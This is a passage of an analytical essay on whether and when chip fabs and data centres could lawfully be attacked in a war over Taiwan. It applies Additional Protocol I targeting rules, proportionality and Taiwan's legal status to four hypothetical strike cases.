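China might have to wait even longer to rebuild captured chip plants, because it would probably have to do so without ASML. Germany and Japan had their own oil engineers and could make or bring most of the equipment they needed. Destruction would therefore deny China the plants for much longer than it denied Germany or Japan the oil. The length of the stoppage also matters for deterrence. In the earlier shutdown example, even a stoppage that Beijing regarded as certain had to last more than four years to deter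 it, about twice as long as Germany and Japan needed to restore most of the oil.

Chips are more like ball bearings than fuel in use, though, because equipment that already has them keeps working after the factory is gone. Governments can also stockpile chips and use older ones for many purposes, as Germany used other types of bearings. Losing a plant would therefore matter mainly in a long war or in the competition that followed one, however concentrated the industry is.

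The bombing campaigns also suggest that an attacker should not be too confident that it can identify the one target that matters. American planners knew how many bearings Germany used, but not how easily it could manage with fewer. Estimates of what losing TSMC would cost depend on similar guesses, though these may be better founded for AI chips, because redesigning them for an older process would greatly reduce their performance.

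The loss of Taiwan's plants would make attacks like Iran's more damaging. Suppose that strikes destroyed 5% of America's AI chips. If TSMC were still producing and shipments were doubling every year, as in the earlier example of ageing chips, the industry could replace them with about two and a half weeks of output. If Taiwan's plants had stopped and the United States could get only the modest supply from elsewhere assumed in that example, replacing them would take all of that supply for more than four months. A government that wanted to slow its rival's AI would then have a much stronger reason to attack data centres, and their owners could no longer absorb the loss as easily as Amazon did.

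## When a chip factory or data centre may lawfully be attacked

The law of war permits attacks only on military objectives. Iran defended its strikes on Amazon's data centres by claiming that the centres supported its enemies' military work, which might have made the strikes legal if true. A government that bombed a chip plant would have to make the same kind of case. The usual reasons for bombing one, such as punishing China's economy or keeping TSMC out of Chinese hands, would not be enough.

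A separate body of law, based on the UN Charter, governs whether a state may use force at all. Lawless, in *The International Law Governing a U.S.-China “Great Power” Armed Conflict in Taiwan*, explains that the law of war binds both sides equally, whoever started the fighting. An illegal Chinese invasion would therefore not make every Chinese factory a lawful target.

### The two-part test

Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets two conditions for a military objective. The object must make "an effective contribution to military action" by its "nature, location, purpose or use". Destroying, capturing or neutralising it must also offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. China has joined the treaty. The United States has not, but it accepts the definition as customary law, which binds every state. *Taiwan's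 New Rules of Engagement* (2024), published on the US Military Academy's law-of-war blog Articles of War, reports that Taiwan's armed forces print much the same definition on a card for soldiers.

The test applies to one object at a time. Just Security's July 2026 article on civilian infrastructure says that no sector, network or industry can be a military objective. If an attacker proved that one TSMC fab made chips for missiles, it would have to make a separate case for the next fab. If a site has several separate buildings, only those in military use can qualify. TSMC's importance to the world economy does not affect whether a fab qualifies.

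A fab or data centre isn't military by nature, so it will usually qualify as a military objective only through its use or its purpose. Use means how it is being used now, and purpose means how the enemy intends to use it later. An attacker doesn't have to wait until a plant makes its first military chip, but it needs reliable evidence that the enemy will put the plant to military use, not just that the plant could be converted.

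In July 2026, Ukraine attacked two warehouses of the Russian online retailer Wildberries that President Zelensky said supplied parts for drones. The warehouses made an effective contribution to Russia's military action if they regularly supplied such parts, but they were civilian objects if they only stocked ordinary electronics that the army might buy one day. Many chips leaving a fab are like those ordinary electronics, because nobody has yet committed them to a weapon.

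The military advantage must be concrete, though it need not be immediate. Political, economic and psychological gains don't count, and neither does general pressure on the enemy to give up. A commission that judged claims from the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia suggested otherwise in a case about the bombing of a power station, writing that few military advantages are more evident than "effective pressure to end an armed conflict". Just Security rejects this reasoning. If pressure were enough, an attacker could justify bombing almost anything whose loss would hurt the enemy.

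An attacker that is unsure whether an object is a military target must treat it as civilian. The US Defense Department's manual has said so explicitly since 2023. No fixed level of certainty applies, and the more harm a mistake would do to civilians, the surer the attacker needs to be.

### Proportionality and precautions

An attack on a military objective can still be unlawful. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian deaths and injuries and damage to civilian objects would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The attacker must also take all feasible precautions to reduce that harm, for instance by choosing a different weapon, time or target that would achieve the same result.

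A fab's thousands of workers remain civilians even if the plant makes chips for missiles, and some of them are there at any hour. An attacker must also count foreseeable indirect harm, such as the deaths of hospital patients after a power cut. Inconvenience doesn't count, and lawyers disagree about whether a system's loss of function ever does. The trillions of dollars in losses that dominate the economic debate would therefore count for little unless the chip shortage foreseeably led to deaths or injuries, perhaps through a lack of medical equipment.

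The duty to take precautions makes it harder to justify bombing a chip factory that could be shut down remotely. Bloomberg reported that ASML could stop its machines this way. A government able to arrange that would have little justification for bombing the factory if the shutdown gave the same military advantage.

The rules are looser at sea. Kraska, in *Distinction, Proportionality, and Precautions in Attacks at Sea in the New Era*, writes that states at war may capture or destroy shipping that sustains the enemy's war effort, and need to take only "reasonable" precautions. The stricter rules apply when a ship or aircraft fires at a target on land. China might therefore have more legal freedom to stop the fuel and materials that Taiwan's fabs import than to bomb the fabs. But the right to stop neutral ships exists only in wars between states, and China denies that a war over Taiwan would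 be one.

### The dispute over war-sustaining industry

The United States reads the first half of the test more broadly than most countries do. It accepts as a target anything that contributes effectively to an enemy's "war-fighting or war-sustaining capability", and Kraska notes that it applies this wording on land as well as at sea. The standard example is oil that the enemy's army doesn't use itself but that is exported to pay for weapons. The Union destroyed the Confederacy's cotton during the American Civil War for the same reason.

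The argument for this view is that money supplies an army with weapons as surely as a factory does. Most states reject it because the link between revenue and fighting is too remote. Nearly every business helps to pay for a war, and whether losing its revenue weakens an army depends on markets, budgets and purchasing decisions. A refinery that fuels the army's tanks is a military objective under either view.

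Defenders of the American position narrow the disagreement by saying that the United States still applies both halves of the test to each object and has no special rule for economic targets. Even the broad reading might not justify attacking a chip plant in a short war over Taiwan, because a government can spend reserves or borrow for some months after its exports stop.

The broad reading would also put America's friends at risk of attack. Chips make up about a fifth of Taiwan's economy, so Beijing could use Washington's wording and say that TSMC's exports sustain the island's defence. If the United States bombed SMIC's plants because of the money they earned, it would have trouble condemning a Chinese strike on TSMC's.

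### What lawyers made of the Gulf strikes

Just Security's analysis of Iran's attacks on Amazon says that a data centre can be a military objective if armed forces use it to process intelligence, plan operations or run AI systems. The particular building has to serve the armed forces, so a military contract with Amazon is not enough. No public evidence shows that the buildings Iran hit served them. If the buildings were not doing so, and were not about to, the strikes were illegal. An attacker has to establish a target's role before it fires, so Iran's stated aim of finding out what the data centres did for its enemies cannot justify an attack.

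Just Security reached no final verdict on the Iranian attacks because too little was known, but Moffet and Travers, in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, call them likely war crimes. They add that even if the data centres had held military systems, bombing them might have been indiscriminate, since a bomb can't hit only the military servers. They have a point about the danger to hospitals and water supplies that depend on the cloud. But the prevailing view is that once part of an indivisible building qualifies as a military objective, the whole building does, so a strike aimed at it is not indiscriminate just because civilians use it too.

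The United States, Israel and Denmark say that an attacker judging proportionality need not count damage to the civilian parts of a building used partly by the military, because the whole building is a military objective and proportionality protects only civilian objects. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says that the attacker must count it. Suppose that an army uses 5 of the 100 server rooms in a data centre. On the three states' view, the attacker counts the people inside, the neighbouring buildings and any foreseeable deaths elsewhere. On the ICRC's view, it also counts damage to the other 95 rooms.

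Articles of War's *Targeting Dual-Use Structures* (2021) criticises both views. The first lets a minor military use remove a large civilian building's protection. The second contradicts the text of the rule and could encourage armies to shelter in big civilian buildings. The article suggests treating parts of a building as separate objects when the attacker can identify the military part and hit it alone. According to the article, no state was known to have adopted this approach. It would seldom protect the civilian parts of a data centre, because a fire in one room can destroy the rest. Denmark and Israel sometimes spare civilian parts of buildings as a matter of policy.

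This dispute matters even more for chip plants. If a fab made 2% of its chips for missiles, then under the American view an attacker could ignore the loss of the production lines that made the other 98%.

Governments can reduce the problem by keeping military and civilian work apart, which the law requires where feasible. Just Security cites South Korea, which built a separate data centre for its armed forces, so North Korean attacks on that centre in 2017 did not affect civilian services. Taiwan could have its weapons chips made in separate, older plants where the designs allow. China would then have a much weaker legal case for striking the leading-edge fabs that the rest of the world depends on.

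### Taiwan's status and consent

China regards Taiwan as a domestic matter, and under the prevailing legal view a war between them would at first count as a non-international conflict, according to the article on prisoners of war in Articles of War's *Lieber Studies Indo-Pacific Volume* series. If the United States intervened, there would also be a second, international conflict. The whole war could become international if Washington took overall control of Taiwan's forces.

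Whether the war is classed as international or internal affects how people are treated more than what may be attacked, because the same definition of a military objective applies in both. The Global Taiwan Institute (2026) points out that the Geneva Conventions also protect non-combatants in internal conflicts. But in an internal conflict, China could prosecute captured Taiwanese soldiers simply for fighting, which would give a soldier ordered to help disable a fab another reason to hesitate.

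Taiwan's status matters more for the right to use force. Ku's *Talking Points* cites a study that found about 142 countries had endorsed China's principle that Taiwan is part of China. If so, an American strike on a Taiwanese fab is a strike on Chinese territory, whatever Taipei wants. Ku thinks the reply that best fits American policy is that Taiwan is at least a "de facto regime", a government that has long controlled its territory without general recognition. On this argument, China may not use force against Taiwan, and other states may help defend it. *Taiwan Statehood (or not) and its Ramification for Armed Conflict* (Jensen, Crawford and colleagues, 2024) likewise concludes that Taiwan can claim self-defence and ask for help, publicly or privately, without formalities.

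A request from Taiwan for help against an invasion would not clearly include consent to bomb TSMC. Taiwan's defence minister said in 2023 that its forces would not tolerate such bombing, Tom's Hardware reported, so the United States could hardly assume that Taiwan agreed. If it bombed the plant without consent, it would be using force against the government it claimed to be defending. The United States would still have to show that the plant was a military objective even if Taiwan consented.

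### Four cases

#### China strikes a Taiwanese fab that makes some military chips

China's best argument for attacking the fab is that it is producing chips under contract for Taiwan's missiles. The civilian share of its output would not protect it from attack, and losing the fab could prevent Taiwan from replacing the missiles it fired.

The best reply is that a short war could end before the loss of a fab affected the fighting. If a fab that makes AI processors stopped, finished chips could keep shipping for about four months, and missile makers may also hold stocks. If China expected to win in weeks, it couldn't easily claim a definite military advantage from attacking the fab. Its case would be much stronger in a long war.

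The legality of attacking a chip factory depends on whether the armed forces have ordered chips from that building, how large their stocks are, whether another plant could take over and how long the war is likely to last. If the United States had joined the war, chips for American weapons would count too. Depriving American companies of AI chips would not count as a military reason, but that aim would not make the strike illegal if China also had a genuine one.

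#### The United States strikes a fab under Chinese occupation

Purpose matters here because the plant may not yet be making anything for China. Washington could argue that any government that captured the world's best chip plants during a war would surely use them for its armed forces first, and that waiting for proof would be reckless.

If David Sacks is right that withholding supplies would leave occupied fabs idle, bombing them would offer little military advantage, which weakens the legal case for a strike. Even if Chinese engineers could restart the plants, that would take time, and American intelligence could watch for signs of military production. A fab that became useful only years after the fighting would help China in a later rivalry rather than in the current war.

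An order from Beijing to make chips for weapons, together with evidence that the plant could deliver them during the war, would strongly support the legal case for a strike. The presence of Chinese soldiers guarding the building would not, unless they were using the building itself to fight. The United States would also struggle to justify the attack as a reprisal, which is an otherwise illegal act meant to make an enemy stop breaking the law of war. A reprisal requires a warning and the failure of other remedies, and it may be aimed only at the state responsible, but this attack would destroy Taiwanese property.

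#### Taiwan destroys its own plants

Taiwan's demolition of its own plants is the easiest case to defend. In the law of war, an attack is an act of violence against the enemy. Articles of War explains that Taiwanese forces who destroy Taiwanese objects out of military necessity are not carrying out an attack, so the two-part test doesn't apply. Its example is destruction that hampers the enemy's operations, while the broken nest is meant mainly to punish China's economy, so an opponent could say that it is not a military necessity. But the economic aim would not make the demolition an illegal attack, though it might make it illegal for another country to bomb the plants.

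Taiwan would still have to protect its own civilians by getting workers out and preventing the release of dangerous chemicals. Its freedom to destroy a fab could also depend on who controlled the building at the time, because under Article 49 of the protocol, the rules on attacks cover even a country's own territory once the enemy controls it. The law therefore favours early destruction, which also deters more but does Taiwan the most harm if it goes on to win.

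McKinney and Harris's other threat, to hit chip plants on the mainland, has no such exemption. Taiwan could lawfully strike a plant that supplied China's armed forces if the plant's loss would matter in the war. But if Taiwan announced in advance that its aim was economic punishment, the announcement would be evidence that the strike was unlawful.

#### Either side strikes a data centre that runs military AI

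A data centre being used to help choose targets or analyse intelligence contributes to the fighting now, and destroying it could have an effect within minutes. That makes it a clearer military objective than most fabs. Just Security and UNIDIR both argue that backup copies elsewhere don't change this. But Just Security adds that backups reduce the military advantage of hitting any one building, and so reduce how much civilian harm the attacker may lawfully cause.

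The strongest argument against such a strike is usually that outsiders rarely know what a commercial data centre is running or which hospitals depend on it. If a company trained a model in a data centre but the army now runs that model elsewhere, the data centre is no longer contributing to military action. The legality of a strike would depend on what the building was being used for at the time, how good the attacker's evidence was, and what else would fail if it were hit.

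The strikes imagined under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction are harder to justify because they might come in peacetime. The UN Charter allows self-defence against an armed attack, and a rival's training run is not an armed attack. Even during a war, a commercial project that might someday produce a decisive weapon would count as civilian unless there was reliable evidence that the armed forces were going to use it. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a state project modelled on the Manhattan Project. Such a project would supply much of that evidence and so make American data centres easier to attack lawfully.

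### Can a threat to break the law be believed?

A lawful strike can still be a serious mistake. American missiles could legally destroy a mainland fab that supplied China's army, but the strike could widen the war for little gain. Obeying the law can also benefit a government. Schmitt and Jensen (2026), in *Law as "Friction"*, argue that assessments of war misjudge the effects of legal compliance when they treat it only as a constraint. The United States would need Japan's bases and probably help from Australia, South Korea and the Philippines, and Ku thinks that all four feel more bound by the UN Charter than the United States does. If the United States lost the use of those bases because it attacked TSMC illegally, that would help China far more than capturing a fab could.

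A threat should be less believable if carrying it out would be illegal, since officers must refuse clearly unlawful orders and allies may refuse to help, but recent American conduct weakens this reason for doubt. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Hegseth removed senior military lawyers and abolished teams meant to limit harm to civilians. In July 2026, President Trump threatened to destroy a bridge or power plant each time Iran fired at a ship in the Strait of Hormuz. Just Security judged that this would be illegal unless each target was a military objective in its own right, but American forces had already been bombing Iranian bridges and energy sites. Beijing could reasonably conclude that the law would not stop Washington. It might also conclude that Washington would not keep a promise to spare the chip plants if China held back, which would undermine deterrence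 because it depends on that promise as much as on the threat.

According to an article on information warfare in Articles of War's *Lieber Studies Indo-Pacific Volume* (2026), China is one of six founders of a global initiative to strengthen respect for the law of war, and the initiative's leaders are due to meet in Jordan on 7 December 2026. China's role as a founder is weak evidence of how it would fight, but it would make an attack on a civilian fab more embarrassing.

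Washington could make its threat lawful by limiting it to captured plants that began making chips for China's armed forces, and only if this would affect the war. Allies could support that threat more easily, and Beijing would have less reason to think that American officers would refuse to carry it out. But it would deter China only from using the plants for its military, not from capturing them. It would also leave China free to make chips for civilian AI, which is much of what O'Brien and Colby want to prevent.
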